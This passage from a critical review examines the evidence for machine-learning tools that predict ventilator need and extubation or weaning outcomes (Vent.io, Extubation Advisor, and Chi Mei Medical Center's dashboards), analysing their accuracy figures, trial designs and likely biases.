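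The same study tried adapting the network to each patient without waiting for outcomes. Before making a prediction, the program hides some of the patient's measurements and adjusts the network to reconstruct them. It then restores the original network before the next prediction. This raised the AUROC to 0.850 at the first hospital and from 0.753 to 0.772 on MIMIC-IV. When the researchers let the adjustments accumulate from patient to patient, the AUROC on MIMIC-IV rose to about 0.80 and then declined, so automatic updating can cause the drift it is meant to correct.

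The most recent test compared Vent.io with doctors. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Lu and Nemati collected 247 predictions from physicians in two medical ICUs at UCSD about whether a patient would need intubation within 24 hours. Vent.io's AUROC was only 0.752, while a new version that also used chest X-rays reached 0.860.

| Predictor | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 21% | 96% | 25% |
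| Vent.io | 74% | 37% | 14% |
| With chest X-rays, first version | 39% | 83% | 24% |
| With chest X-rays, second version | 30% | 91% | 32% |

The physicians identified 3 of the 14 patients who needed a ventilator and wrongly expected intubation in 9 of the other 233. Vent.io identified far more, but it also flagged 63% of the patients who did not need a ventilator, a false-alarm rate that would be hard to tolerate on a working unit.

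The models and the physicians were apparently tested on different sets of cases, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The paper describes the predictions as matched in time, but 14 events could not produce the models' reported sensitivities. The percentages for all three models closely fit 23 events and 166 non-events. The physicians' sensitivity is also uncertain, because they correctly predicted only 3 of 14 events and the true value could be anywhere from about 8% to 48%.

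An AUROC of 0.752 would trigger retraining under the group's own plan, which the paper does not mention, but Vent.io had not necessarily drifted. On stored UCSD records of patients with chest X-rays, a model that did not use the images had almost the same AUROC, 0.757. The choice of patients, or the way the researchers scored the predictions, may therefore explain more of the drop than the passage of time.

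### How a useful alert can look like an error

Once a hospital turns the alerts on, the monthly check becomes harder to interpret, because an alert that prevents an event looks like a false alert. Lu and Nemati, for example, count an alert as false if no ventilation follows within the prediction window.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will need a ventilator under usual care. The model flags 30 of them, along with 140 patients who will not need one. Now suppose staff see the alerts and keep 10 of the 30 off the ventilator.

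| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ventilated | 30 | 20 |
| Flagged and not ventilated | 140 | 150 |
| Ventilated without a flag | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 18% | 12% |

Sensitivity and PPV have both fallen, even though the model has not changed and ten patients have avoided a ventilator. The AUROC would fall too, because those ten patients had high predicted risks but now count as having had no event. If it dropped below 0.85, the plan would require retraining. In the new training data, patients like those ten would do well, so the model would learn to assign them a lower risk. Staff might then stop receiving the alerts that had kept such patients off the ventilator.

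Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is if staff respond by intubating patients who would have recovered without a tube. A rise or fall in accuracy after launch could therefore have several causes. A hospital could distinguish these causes by hiding the alerts for a randomly chosen group of beds and measuring accuracy there, but the published plan for Vent.io does not include such a group.

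### No test of benefit yet

Lam and colleagues wrote that without a randomized trial they could not say with confidence that Vent.io improves outcomes, and that they were now in a strong position to design one. By late 2026 the group had published no study in which clinicians acted on Vent.io's alerts. The group has gone further with its sepsis model. After that model went live in two emergency departments, more patients received the recommended treatment and fewer died in hospital, according to a before-and-after study that Lu and Nemati cite. Four of Vent.io's developers co-founded a company that sells decision-support tools, so a trial by independent researchers would be especially valuable.

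*Integrating Clinical Guidelines and AI to Improve Respiratory Failure Management*, from the same group, describes a system that advises on treatment after an alert, for patients at high risk of needing a ventilator. One model estimates whether high-flow oxygen or NIV would suit the patient better, and a large language model checks the advice against clinical guidelines and the patient's notes. In 1,261 past ICU stays, patients whose treatment matched the system's advice did better. Among those for whom it favoured high-flow oxygen, 46 of the 188 who received it went on a ventilator, compared with 9 of the 17 who did not. The second group is small, and doctors may have had good reasons for choosing a different treatment. Physicians who reviewed 20 cases found errors in 11 and judged that two could have caused severe harm.

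## Extubation Advisor in Canada: testing a tool with the clinicians who use it

The developers of Vent.io have not yet reported how clinicians respond to its alerts. The Canadian group behind Extubation Advisor began interviewing clinicians before its tool had influenced any patient's care. At the end of a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), the tool gives respiratory therapists and doctors a report that estimates the risk of extubation failure. The group planned its research in stages: a study to build the model, an observational study at one hospital, a small bedside study, a pilot randomized trial, and a trial large enough to measure benefit. By late 2026, the group had reached the pilot trial.

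### Variation between breaths

Most measures of readiness for extubation are averages. The best known, the rapid shallow breathing index (RSBI), is the breathing rate divided by the volume of each breath in litres. A patient who takes 30 breaths a minute, each of 0.3 litres, scores 100. A score above 105 is the usual warning sign.

Extubation Advisor instead uses the timing of individual breaths. If two patients both average 20 breaths a minute, but one breathes exactly every 3 seconds and the other at intervals of 2 to 4 seconds, the second has higher breathing-rate variability. The developers hypothesized that a healthy body constantly adjusts its breathing and that a body under strain loses some of this flexibility. An SBT adds strain, so low variability during the test may mean that the patient will not cope without the tube.

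*Do heart and respiratory rate variability improve prediction of extubation outcomes* (Seely, Bravi and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea in the Weaning and Variability Evaluation (WAVE) study, which enrolled 721 patients at 12 centres. A sensor on the ventilator tubing recorded carbon dioxide, which rises with each exhalation. Software timed the gaps between breaths and calculated 82 measures of how they varied, plus 97 measures of how the heartbeat varied. The researchers excluded 287 patients because of protocol violations, technical problems or poor signals. Of the remaining 434, 51 (12%) needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours.

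Eight breathing measures and two heartbeat measures differed significantly between patients with failed and successful extubations. All ten were recorded during the spontaneous breathing trial (SBT); measures taken before it did not distinguish the groups. The variance of the gaps between breaths was about 30% lower in the patients whose extubation failed. Their breathing also repeated patterns for shorter stretches, which the researchers interpreted as slightly more chaotic. Describing their breathing as "low variability" is therefore a simplification, because the gaps were more similar in length but followed a less orderly sequence.

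The model uses a separate logistic regression to convert each of five breathing measures into a risk between 0 and 1, then averages the five risks to get the WAVE score. The researchers randomly split the patients 500 times, each time building the model on most of them and testing it on a held-back tenth.

| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAVE score | 0.69 | 75% | 59% | 18% |
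| Breathing rate | 0.63 | 50% | 66% | 17% |
| RSBI | 0.61 | 50% | 72% | 18% |
| Heart rate | 0.51 | 50% | 55% | 11% |

The WAVE score was the best of these, but its AUROC of 0.69 is modest. With only 51 failures, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.61 to 0.77. Among the 434 patients, the more sensitive WAVE score would have caught about 13 more failures than the RSBI but raised about 50 more false alarms, which is why the two have the same PPV.

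### The score and the clinicians' own judgement

Just before each extubation, after the team had decided to go ahead, research staff recorded whether the team thought the risk of failure was low (under 5%), average (5 to 15%) or high (over 15%). The actual failure rates roughly matched these ratings: extubation failed in 5% of the 123 patients rated low, 13% of the 206 rated average and 27% of the 45 rated high. Those counts give the clinicians an AUROC of about 0.65, using only three levels of risk, which is higher than the RSBI's and not clearly lower than the WAVE score's, though the paper does not make this comparison.

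The WAVE score seemed to add most to clinicians' judgment when they were already worried about a patient. Among patients the team rated high risk, about 42% of those with a score above 0.5 failed extubation, compared with 27% of the whole high-risk group. Among patients rated low or average risk, about 14% of those with a score above 0.5 failed, compared with about 10% of the whole group.

Seely and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.82 for the score in patients rated high risk and 0.87 in those with an RSBI above 105. Both figures are probably too high because the researchers calculated them on the patients they had used to build the model, as they acknowledge, and the two groups contained only 12 and 6 failures. The protocol for their later randomized trial repeats both figures without this warning.

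### The observational study in Ottawa

*Feasibility of implementing Extubation Advisor, a clinical decision support tool* (Sarti, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage, which brought the score into two 28-bed ICUs at The Ottawa Hospital between June 2017 and October 2018. The study enrolled 117 patients who had been on a ventilator for at least 24 hours. Respiratory therapists entered each patient's details while the software collected the breathing signal from the bedside monitor.

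The resulting report combined the model's estimate of the risk of failure, the RSBI, an extubation-readiness checklist, and the therapist's and doctor's joint impression of the risk as high or low. The researchers waited until 72 hours after extubation to send it to clinicians, to avoid influencing care. This made the study close to a silent-mode test, except that clinicians eventually saw the output and could comment on it.

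The software mostly worked, producing a report for 71 of the 80 extubations in a median of about two and a half minutes. The researchers recorded 206 SBTs but discarded 55, 43 of which had technical problems, leaving 151. Losing a fifth of all SBTs to technical problems matters more for a bedside tool than for a research dataset, because the clinician still has to make a decision about that patient.

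Extubation failed, meaning reintubation or death within 48 hours, in 12 of the 80 patients.

| Model's estimate | Extubations | Failures | Failure rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 (low risk) | 46 | 5 | 10.9% (3.6% to 23.6%) |
| 0.50 or above (high risk) | 34 | 7 | 20.6% (8.7% to 37.9%) |

The gap of about 10 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to +27 points. If the score had no predictive value, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. If two of the seven high-risk patients whose extubation failed had scored just under 0.50, the failure rates would have been nearly equal, at 14.6% and 15.6%.

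The risk groups differed less in Ottawa than in the WAVE study. In the WAVE data, the high-risk group failed extubation more than four times as often as the low-risk group (18.7% against 4.3%), while in Ottawa it failed about twice as often. Some weakening is normal when a model is applied to new patients, and 12 failures are too few to show how much of it was chance. Sarti and colleagues describe their result as in line with WAVE, and caution that they designed their study to test feasibility, not accuracy.

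The study did not report how well the clinicians' impression alone predicted failure, so it cannot show whether the model or the clinicians did better. When both rated the risk as high, 3 of 8 extubations failed. Assuming the clinicians rated every patient, the model alone rated another 26 as high risk. Extubation failed in 4 of them (15%), the same rate as among all 80 patients. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the pattern in the WAVE study, where a high score predicted failure poorly unless the clinicians were also worried.

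### What the respiratory therapists thought

In North America, respiratory therapists usually run spontaneous breathing trials (SBTs) and report the results to a doctor, who makes the final decision. The therapists would therefore do most of the work that Extubation Advisor requires. The researchers sent them a questionnaire about entering the data, sent therapists and doctors another about the report, and interviewed 15 therapists in person.

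The questionnaire responses were favourable, but they are weak evidence because there were few of them. For data entry, 94% of responses gave a rating of average or better, but the researchers received only 52 of 245 questionnaires. Only 11 doctors and five therapists assessed the report, and 82% of the doctors rated it average or better, compared with three of the therapists (60%).

In the interviews, seven therapists viewed the tool positively, five viewed it negatively and three were neutral. Most found it easy to use and thought it would fit into their work. Some liked the checklist because it made them look into things about the patient that they would not normally have considered. One thought the report could help a "fence-sitter", or a new therapist who had not yet seen many extubations go wrong.

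All five critics had more than 12 years of experience. They doubted that a computer could match their judgement, and one therapist reported that senior colleagues felt the tool "degrades our profession". The researchers had not expected therapists to worry so strongly about their jobs. The study was recording each therapist's estimate of risk next to the model's, and one therapist asked, if the therapists' estimates turned out to be poor, "are we keeping our jobs at the end of the day?" The hospital had been cutting therapists' posts for four years.

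The researchers had included the therapists' impression to give therapists more of a voice in the decision. Many therapists took it as a test of their competence, partly because the team had explained the study badly and the training sessions missed people on other shifts. Some were reluctant to take part. The misunderstanding could also damage the data, since a therapist who expects to be graded may give the safest answer instead of an honest one, and that answer goes into the report.

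The interviews included no doctors, although the therapists believed that doctors would do what they wanted regardless. Seely, the senior author, founded the company commercializing the tool, and he and a colleague on the study are co-inventors on related patents.

### Putting the report in front of clinicians

In the next study, clinicians saw the report while they could still act on it. *Extubation Advisor* (Hryciw, Hudek and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase I interventional study in three mixed ICUs that examined how the tool worked at the bedside, how useful clinicians found it, and what helped or hindered its use. The study enrolled 31 participants between October 2021 and January 2023, according to the registry entry copied in BiotechHunter's *Extubation Advisor*.

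The researchers set targets in advance for consent (50%), complete data (90%), reports generated in real time (75%) and reports reviewed in real time (80%). *Liberation from mechanical ventilation using Extubation Advisor Decision Support (LEADS)* (Burns, Allan and colleagues, 2025) reports that they met all but the last. The software could deliver reports promptly, but clinicians did not review enough of them in real time.

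This is a serious shortfall because an unread report cannot change a decision. Doctors may decide on extubation at a busy bedside a few minutes after the SBT, and they may already have made up their minds. The Ottawa Hospital's *Made-in-Ottawa tool helps decide when critically ill patients can breathe* describes three months of bedside use there and very positive feedback from doctors, but doctors can like a tool without opening its report.

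In an interview for the University of Ottawa's *Turning ICU monitoring data into decision support for ventilation care*, Seely named adoption as one of three main barriers, along with poorly connected hospital data and the continuing cost of meeting medical device regulations. He said many clinicians want rigorous testing before they will use a tool routinely. However, this tool can't be tested rigorously unless clinicians use it.

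### The LEADS pilot trial

Burns leads the LEADS pilot, the group's first randomized trial of the tool. The original plan was to enrol 100 adults at about 10 Canadian ICUs over a year. Patients had to have been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours and be about to have their first SBT. A central computer system assigns half the patients to Extubation Advisor and half to usual care.

In the Extubation Advisor group, staff connect a laptop to the patient's monitor, and the tool produces a report after every SBT. The therapist goes through the report with a doctor or leaves it at the bedside. The doctor then says whether they viewed it and rates its usefulness from 1 to 6. By this stage, the report also suggests ways to lower the patient's risk of failure. The doctor still decides what to do, and no score requires anyone to delay an extubation.

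Patients in the usual-care group have SBTs without the tool. Staff in both groups use ordinary criteria for extubation, but only those in the Extubation Advisor group have to complete the written checklist. The trial therefore tests the tool and the checklist together. If patients in that group did better, the checklist might be the reason, and Burns and colleagues cite a study in which a standard assessment before extubation reduced failures. A third group with the checklist but no prediction would separate the two effects, though the trial would need more patients.

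The main outcome is the number of patients recruited, with a target of one or two a month at each centre. The trial has five other feasibility targets:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients approached who consent | More than 75% |
| Consenting patients whom the centre randomizes | More than 95% |
| Reports generated and delivered | More than 80% |
| SBTs in which the patient gets the other group's care | Less than 10% |
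| Patients with complete outcome data | More than 90% |

The planned size suits these questions. If staff follow the protocol for 80 of 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for adherence is about 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to decide whether a larger trial is practical. An independent board also checks extubation failures halfway through, in case the reports are causing harm.

In the protocol, the researchers promise an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in their assigned group whatever care they received. But they also plan to exclude from the final analysis patients in the Extubation Advisor group whose extubation did not follow a report. Reports may be missing more often when an extubation is rushed or unplanned, and such extubations probably fail more often. If so, excluding these patients from only one group would make the tool look better than it is. This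 hardly matters for counting recruits in the pilot, but the researchers hope to include the pilot patients in the definitive trial, where it could bias the results.

### A larger target and an unclear status

The plan has since grown. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Liberation From Mechanical Ventilation Using Extubation Advisor Decision Support*, last updated in April 2026, gives a target of 200 patients and lists 12 hospitals. MedPath's copy lists 24 sites. The eligibility rules are also looser. Patients can now join up to 48 hours before an expected first SBT, instead of 24, and an earlier SBT excludes them only under narrower conditions. The protocol had said that the team would reconsider its exclusions if recruitment was slow.

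The registry lists the trial as recruiting, with an end date of 31 December 2026. But the University of Ottawa describes a 100-patient feasibility trial as complete and says Seely and Burns have applied for funding for a definitive trial with 700 patients. Both could be true if the team reached its original target and kept recruiting, but neither source explains the difference. The group had published no results by late 2026.

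Recruitment appears to have been slower than planned. The trial began in April 2024. If it reaches 200 patients by the end of 2026, it will have enrolled about six a month, or an average of one every two months at each of 12 hospitals. The target was one to two a month per hospital. The comparison is rough because some hospitals probably joined late.

### How large a definitive trial would have to be

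With 50 patients in each group of the pilot and a failure rate of 15%, seven or eight patients would be expected to fail extubation under usual care. If Extubation Advisor prevented a third of failures, which would be a large benefit, the expected number in the other group would be five. A difference of two or three patients could easily arise by chance. A trial of this size would have only about a one in nine chance of detecting the benefit, and a trial of 200 patients would have about a one in five chance. A null result would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the tool works, and a strikingly large benefit would more likely be due to luck than to a true effect of that size.

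A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the failure rate under usual care and *p*₂ the rate with the tool. Starting from 15%, the totals for both groups are:

| Failure rate with the tool | Share of failures prevented | Total patients |
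|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | Half | About 550 |
| 10% | A third | About 1,360 |
| 12% | A fifth | About 4,060 |

A trial with 700 patients could reliably detect a fall in extubation failure from 15% to about 8%, but that seems too much to expect. Suppose the score flags 75% of failures, as in the WAVE study, doctors read 80% of the reports, and acting on a warning prevents a third of the failures it predicts. The tool would then prevent a fifth of all failures (0.75 × 0.8 × 1/3), and a trial would need about 4,000 patients to detect that reduction.

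The failure rate may not be the best outcome, because a unit can lower it by keeping everyone on the ventilator longer. The pilot also measures the time from randomization to successful extubation, where success means that the patient then breathes without support for at least 48 hours. Needless delays and failed attempts both lengthen this time. Most patients eventually reach this outcome, which gives a trial more events to analyze. If 600 of 700 patients did so, the trial could reliably detect an increase of about a quarter in the rate at which patients come off the ventilator successfully, which is still a large effect to expect from a report that doctors are free to ignore.

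Even a small benefit could justify the tool's cost. Burns and colleagues cite an economic model from their own research group in which the tool would pay for itself if it reduced extubation failure by as little as 0.25%. A hospital stay costs about 102,000 Canadian dollars when extubation fails, compared with 51,000 when it succeeds. But patients whose extubation fails tend to be sicker to begin with, so preventing the failure would probably save less than the full difference.

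Health Canada has approved Extubation Advisor as a medical device, and it can also be sold in the European Union, so hospitals can use it before the LEADS trial's results are known. The Ottawa Hospital began a one-year period of use in its ICU in October 2025. In a press release on Business Wire, the hospital's head of critical care, Kwadwo Kyeremanteng, said that the tool "has the potential to improve patient outcomes". The hospital is also a LEADS site, and routine use there could make it harder to keep the tool's reports from being used in the care of patients in the usual-care group.

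## Ventilator weaning tools in Taiwan: one randomized trial and several before-and-after studies

The Canadian pilot has no published results yet, but hospitals in Taiwan have been comparing patients weaned with and without a prediction tool since 2008. All four weaning studies that Gupta and colleagues found are from Taiwan. One is a randomized trial, and the other three evaluate dashboards at Chi Mei Medical Center in Tainan. Patients in the trial spent several fewer days on the ventilator when doctors used the tool. The dashboard studies mostly found much smaller differences, which may have had other causes.

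### The randomized trial

Under Taiwan's national health insurance, patients who have been on a ventilator for more than 21 days move to special units called respiratory care centres. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Verification of A Clinical Decision Support System for Ventilator Weaning*, tested their tool in a 16-bed centre in the middle of Taiwan. The tool, a support vector machine trained on 348 earlier cases, used 11 inputs, including age, level of consciousness, the rapid shallow breathing index (RSBI), pneumonia acquired on the ventilator, and days ventilated so far.

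The researchers randomly assigned 380 patients to two equal groups. In one, weaning began when the tool gave a probability of success above 50% and the attending physician agreed. In the other, the physician alone decided when to begin weaning. Patients in both groups then had a 60-minute spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), and those who tolerated it came off the ventilator. Weaning counted as successful if the patient then breathed without help for more than 72 hours.

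Patients in the tool group spent an average of 38.4 days on the ventilator, compared with 43.7 in the control group. Hsu and colleagues give the difference as 5.2 days, and Gupta and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 2.95 to 7.61 days. Doctors weaned 103 of 168 patients (61%) with the tool and 75 of 144 (52%) without it, but this was not a clear gain, because the odds ratio of 1.46 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 2.29. The tool may therefore have helped doctors start weaning earlier in patients who would have come off the ventilator anyway.

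This is the strongest evidence of benefit from any of the Taiwanese tools, but Hsu and colleagues' paper contains several errors. It gives the control group's mean age as 19.98 years, against 77.29 in the tool group, while stating that the groups did not differ in age. It also gives the tool group's weaning rate as 65.3%, although 103 of 168 is 61.3%. Gupta and colleagues asked about a discrepancy between the paper's text and a table and got no answer. They give the trial's mean age as 50.8, which is the average if the mistaken 19.98 is included.

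The main result has a more serious oddity. The standard deviation of ventilator days, which measures how widely patients differed, was 14.89 in the control group but only 3.35 in the tool group. If 3.35 were right, nearly all the patients in the tool group would have spent between about 32 and 45 days on the ventilator. That is hard to believe in a unit where some patients wean soon after arrival and others never do. If the tool group's true standard deviation was the same as the control group's, the interval for the difference would widen to about 2.0 to 8.6 days. There would still be a benefit, provided that the two averages are correct.

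Exclusions after randomization add to the uncertainty. The researchers excluded 22 patients from the tool group and 46 from the control group because they had moved to another hospital, refused further treatment or passed the 63-day limit. If none of these patients was weaned, the success rates among all 380 patients would be 54% with the tool and 39% without it. If all of them were, the rates would be 66% and 64%. The exclusions could also have shortened a group's average time on the ventilator by removing patients who had passed 63 days, or lengthened it by removing patients who were about to wean.

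Hsu and colleagues also report a "sensitivity" of 87.7% for the tool (57 successes among 65 patients) and 61.4% for physicians (43 among 70). These percentages appear to be the share of weaning attempts that succeeded, which is closer to a positive predictive value (PPV). Hsu and colleagues do not explain why the percentages cover only 135 of the 312 patients. They also do not report how often doctors overruled the tool or how often staff assessed each group. If staff assessed patients in the tool group more regularly, the assessments themselves could have shortened those patients' time on the ventilator.

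### The Chi Mei dashboards

Since 2016, Chi Mei's computers have automatically recorded ventilator measurements every minute, an advantage the earlier trial lacked. In *An artificial intelligence system to predict the optimal timing for mechanical ventilation*, Liu, Hung and colleagues (2022) used these data to build models for two steps in weaning. The first step is a switch from control mode, in which the ventilator drives the breathing, to support mode, in which it assists the patient's own breaths. The second is coming off the ventilator. Each step counted as a success if the change lasted at least 48 hours.

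For each step, the researchers trained 11 models, each for a different deadline. A first-step model might predict whether the patient would switch successfully within 60 hours, and a second-step model whether the patient would be off the ventilator within five days. They used 5,873 cases for the first step and 4,172 for the second. The best models had AUROCs of 0.843 to 0.953 for the first step and 0.889 to 0.944 for the second.

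The dashboard automatically takes the measurements from the hospital's records and updates every patient's probabilities every hour. One patient in the published screenshot had been on the ventilator for 63 hours and had a predicted 56% chance of switching successfully by 72 hours. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the team might try the switch.

Like the Northwestern model, these models partly predict staff decisions. In the second-step model for five days, the input most strongly correlated with the outcome was the number of SBTs the patient had already had, which depends on which patients staff thought were nearly ready.

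To justify using so many models, Liu and colleagues took three patients who had left the ventilator after 144, 216 and 242 hours. The 48-hour model correctly predicted that none of them would be off it by 48 hours. The 264-hour model predicted that all three would be off it within 264 hours, which was also correct, although the researchers count these predictions as wrong. The two models predict weaning by different deadlines, so the example doesn't show that either is more accurate.

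The hospital built a similar dashboard for its respiratory care centre. Liao, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Development of an Interactive AI System for the Optimal Timing Prediction*, trained its models on data from 670 patients, and the best model had an AUROC of 0.868. Staff can change a patient's values on the screen and see how the prediction changes. In one example, they lowered the inhaled oxygen from 30% to 25%, reduced a pressure setting, and raised the number of T-piece trials, a form of SBT, from zero to three. The predicted probability of success rose from 32% to 51%.

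Liao and colleagues suggest that staff could use this result to plan treatment by strengthening the patient's breathing muscles, lowering the oxygen and running the trials. The model cannot support that advice. In the training data, patients who had three trials did better largely because staff had chosen patients who looked strong enough for them. Giving three trials to a weaker patient would change the model's prediction without necessarily changing the patient's chances.

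### Outcomes before and after

Both groups compared outcomes before and after the dashboards were introduced. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2024) later made the same kind of comparison with many more patients in *The intervention of artificial intelligence to improve the weaning outcomes of patients*. One part of their study took place in the medical ICU and the other in a Covid-19 ICU.

| Study | Without dashboard | With dashboard | Mean ventilator time |
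|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one ICU ward | 76 patients, July–November 2019 | 91 patients, July–November 2020 | 178.0 hours, then 156.6 |
| Liao and colleagues, respiratory care centre | 57 patients, January–March 2020 | 58 patients, January–March 2021 | 16.7 days, then 16.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, medical ICU | 1,298 patients, May–November 2019 | 1,107 patients, May–November 2020 | 158.7 hours, then 144.3 |
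| Lin and colleagues, Covid-19 ICU | 43 patients, August 2022–April 2023 | 88 patients, same months | 426.0 hours against 244.2 |

The claim that the dashboard shortens intubation by 21 hours comes from the first row. Liu and colleagues write that their study "confirmed" this, but their test gave a *p*-value of 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference. In days, the difference is −0.89 (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 1.02), so the data are compatible with anything from intubation nearly three days shorter to one day longer.

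The figure also covers only patients who came off the ventilator successfully. It excludes those who had a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) or moved to the respiratory care ward, who often need a ventilator longest. If doctors moved such patients out sooner in 2020, the average for the rest would have fallen even if nobody was weaned faster. Two extubations failed in each period, which is reassuring, but these numbers are too small to show that earlier weaning was safe.

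Liao and colleagues report their half-day difference without a measure of spread, a confidence interval or a statistical test. They call the analysis preliminary and ask for a large prospective study. A later literature review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, nevertheless attributes the difference to using the dashboard.

The medical ICU comparison is much more precise because it includes more than 2,400 patients. Ventilator time fell by 14 hours (*p* = 0.077) and the ICU stay by half a day (*p* = 0.194), but neither change was statistically significant. The hospital stay fell significantly, from 25.7 to 22.2 days. Gupta and colleagues combine all 2,536 patients in the study and report 0.65 fewer ventilator days (from 1.32 fewer to 0.02 more) and 3.88 fewer days in hospital (1.86 to 5.89 fewer). Their figures match the result of merging the two parts of the study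 into one comparison, so they mix ordinary ICU patients with Covid-19 patients treated two years later.

The shorter hospital stay is the only clearly significant result in the medical ICU, and the one the dashboard is least likely to explain. Patients went home 3.5 days sooner, but they spent only half a day less in the ICU. The other three days came from shorter stays on the general wards, after patients had left the unit where staff used the dashboard. Spending 14 fewer hours on a ventilator may help patients recover faster, but three days seems too large an effect. A change in how the hospital discharged patients is a more plausible explanation.

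In the Covid-19 ICU, the difference in ventilator time was 182 hours, more than 12 times that in the medical ICU. Both groups were treated in the same months, so the study avoids the problem of comparing different years. But Gupta and colleagues classify it as non-randomized, and a difference this large suggests that the groups differed from the start. If doctors tended to use the dashboard for patients who were already improving, those patients would have come off the ventilator sooner even without the dashboard.

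### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

The Chi Mei researchers compared the same months of the year, so seasonal illness should not explain the results. In the smaller ICU study, patients in the two periods had similar ages and severity scores, and those treated with the dashboard were, if anything, slightly sicker.

But 2020 was the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed who came to hospital and how hospitals used their beds. The number of ventilated patients in the medical ICU fell by 15%, from 1,298 to 1,107. With fewer patients, each nurse and respiratory therapist may have had more time to check who was ready to wean. An interdisciplinary team also built the predictions into the unit's weaning protocol. If this made staff follow the protocol more closely, ventilator time could have fallen even with useless predictions.

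Ventilator time may also have been falling already. If better sedation had cut it by 14 hours a year since 2017, for instance, comparing 2019 with 2020 would give the published result even if the dashboard had no effect. Monthly averages over several years would show such a trend. Following a similar ICU without the dashboard over the same months would be better still, since the pandemic would have affected both units.

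Even the launch date is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe a survey of doctors in autumn 2022, when the dashboard had been online for "nearly two years". Taken literally, that means it launched in late 2020, after the "with dashboard" periods had begun in May and July. The phrase may be imprecise, but if some "with dashboard" patients were treated before the launch, the study is partly comparing patients treated without the tool to others treated without it.

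The two studies also overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other. They come from the same hospital and share several researchers, and the five months of each year that Liu and colleagues studied fall within the seven that Lin and colleagues studied. Some patients may appear in both studies.

### How much the doctors used it

The survey went to all ten ICU physicians, and eight gave valid answers. Two said they used the dashboard regularly, four frequently and two seldom. Gupta and colleagues emphasize that only a quarter used it regularly, which is accurate but a little harsh, because "frequent" use may differ little from "regular" use. On a five-point scale, the physicians rated the dashboard 4.5 on average for ease of use and 4.25 for help with weaning decisions. One who seldom used it commented, much as the senior therapists in Ottawa did, that physicians already had plenty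 of experience in judging when to wean.

The less doctors used the dashboard, the less plausible a large average effect is. Suppose they consulted it for only a quarter of patients and it made no difference to the rest. To lower the overall average by 21 hours, it would have had to save about 86 hours for each patient it was used on, nearly half of the average time on the ventilator in 2019. If they consulted it for three quarters of patients, it would have had to save about 29 hours for each, which is easier to believe. The survey can't show which share is closer to actual use during the comparison, because it took place two years later and did not include the respiratory therapists.

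Liu and colleagues also measured how well the second-step models agreed with the care patients received. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.66 and 0.84. They present this as a strength. It could mean that doctors followed the dashboard, or that the dashboard usually predicted what they would have done anyway, in which case it could rarely have changed care.

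### A model for the final decision

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework*, built a "Stage-3" model at the same hospital for the last decision, whether to remove the tube from a patient who has passed an SBT. The two-step dashboard does not single out this decision. They introduce the model by repeating, as an established result, that the earlier dashboard cut intubation time by about 21 hours.

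The new model uses 12 routine variables, such as oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of inhaled oxygen, leg strength, ventilator pressures and whether the patient was admitted to a medical or surgical department. The data came from 5,202 adults extubated between 2016 and 2022 after a successful SBT. Extubation was counted as a failure in the 381 patients (7.3%) who needed reintubation or any non-invasive ventilation (NIV) within 48 hours. In a randomly chosen test set of 1,561 patients, the model's AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.637 for the RSBI.

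Chen and colleagues count success as the positive outcome, so the measures relevant to a warning of failure are specificity and negative predictive value. The specificity of 76.3% is the share of failures that the model caught, and the negative predictive value of 23.1% is the share of predicted failures that were real. They do not publish the underlying counts, but reconstructing them from the percentages should be accurate to within a patient or two.

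| | Extubation failed | Extubation succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted failure | 87 | 289 | 376 |
| Model predicted success | 27 | 1,158 | 1,185 |
| Total | 114 | 1,447 | 1,561 |

The model flagged about 376 patients, of whom 87 failed extubation and 289 did well. If doctors had postponed every flagged extubation, they would have kept more than three patients on the ventilator needlessly for each failure they might have prevented. By the same method, the RSBI did worse, flagging about 578 patients but identifying only 64 failures.

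Since 92.7% of all these extubations succeeded, predicting success for everyone would have been right 92.7% of the time. The "positive predictive value" of 97.7%, which Chen and colleagues consider a strength, is only 5 percentage points higher.

A lower cut-off makes the warning more practical. The figures above count a patient as a predicted failure if the model gives less than an 85% chance of success. Chen and colleagues mention that lowering this cut-off to 65% raises the share of predicted failures that are real to 72.5%. In the reconstruction, the model would then flag 69 patients, 50 of whom failed. It would miss 64 of the 114 failures, but doctors would have only 19 false alarms.

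### Patients the model never saw

Like the Bern group, Chen and colleagues could test their model only on patients whose doctors had decided to remove the tube. They nevertheless propose a dashboard that shows predictions for all intubated patients. They hope a favourable prediction would prompt staff to consider extubation sooner.

Suppose a patient has healthy lungs and strong legs but cannot cough up mucus. A doctor may therefore leave the tube in. The model does not include cough strength, so it would probably predict that removing the tube would succeed, and the training data contain few such patients to correct that error.

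Selection can also hide the importance of a measurement. Chen and colleagues considered using consciousness scores and the number of times staff had suctioned mucus from the airway, but dropped both because they hardly differed between successful and failed extubations. Consciousness and mucus may still matter. Doctors may already have delayed extubation for most patients who were drowsy or had heavy secretions, so the patients they did extubate looked similar on these measures.

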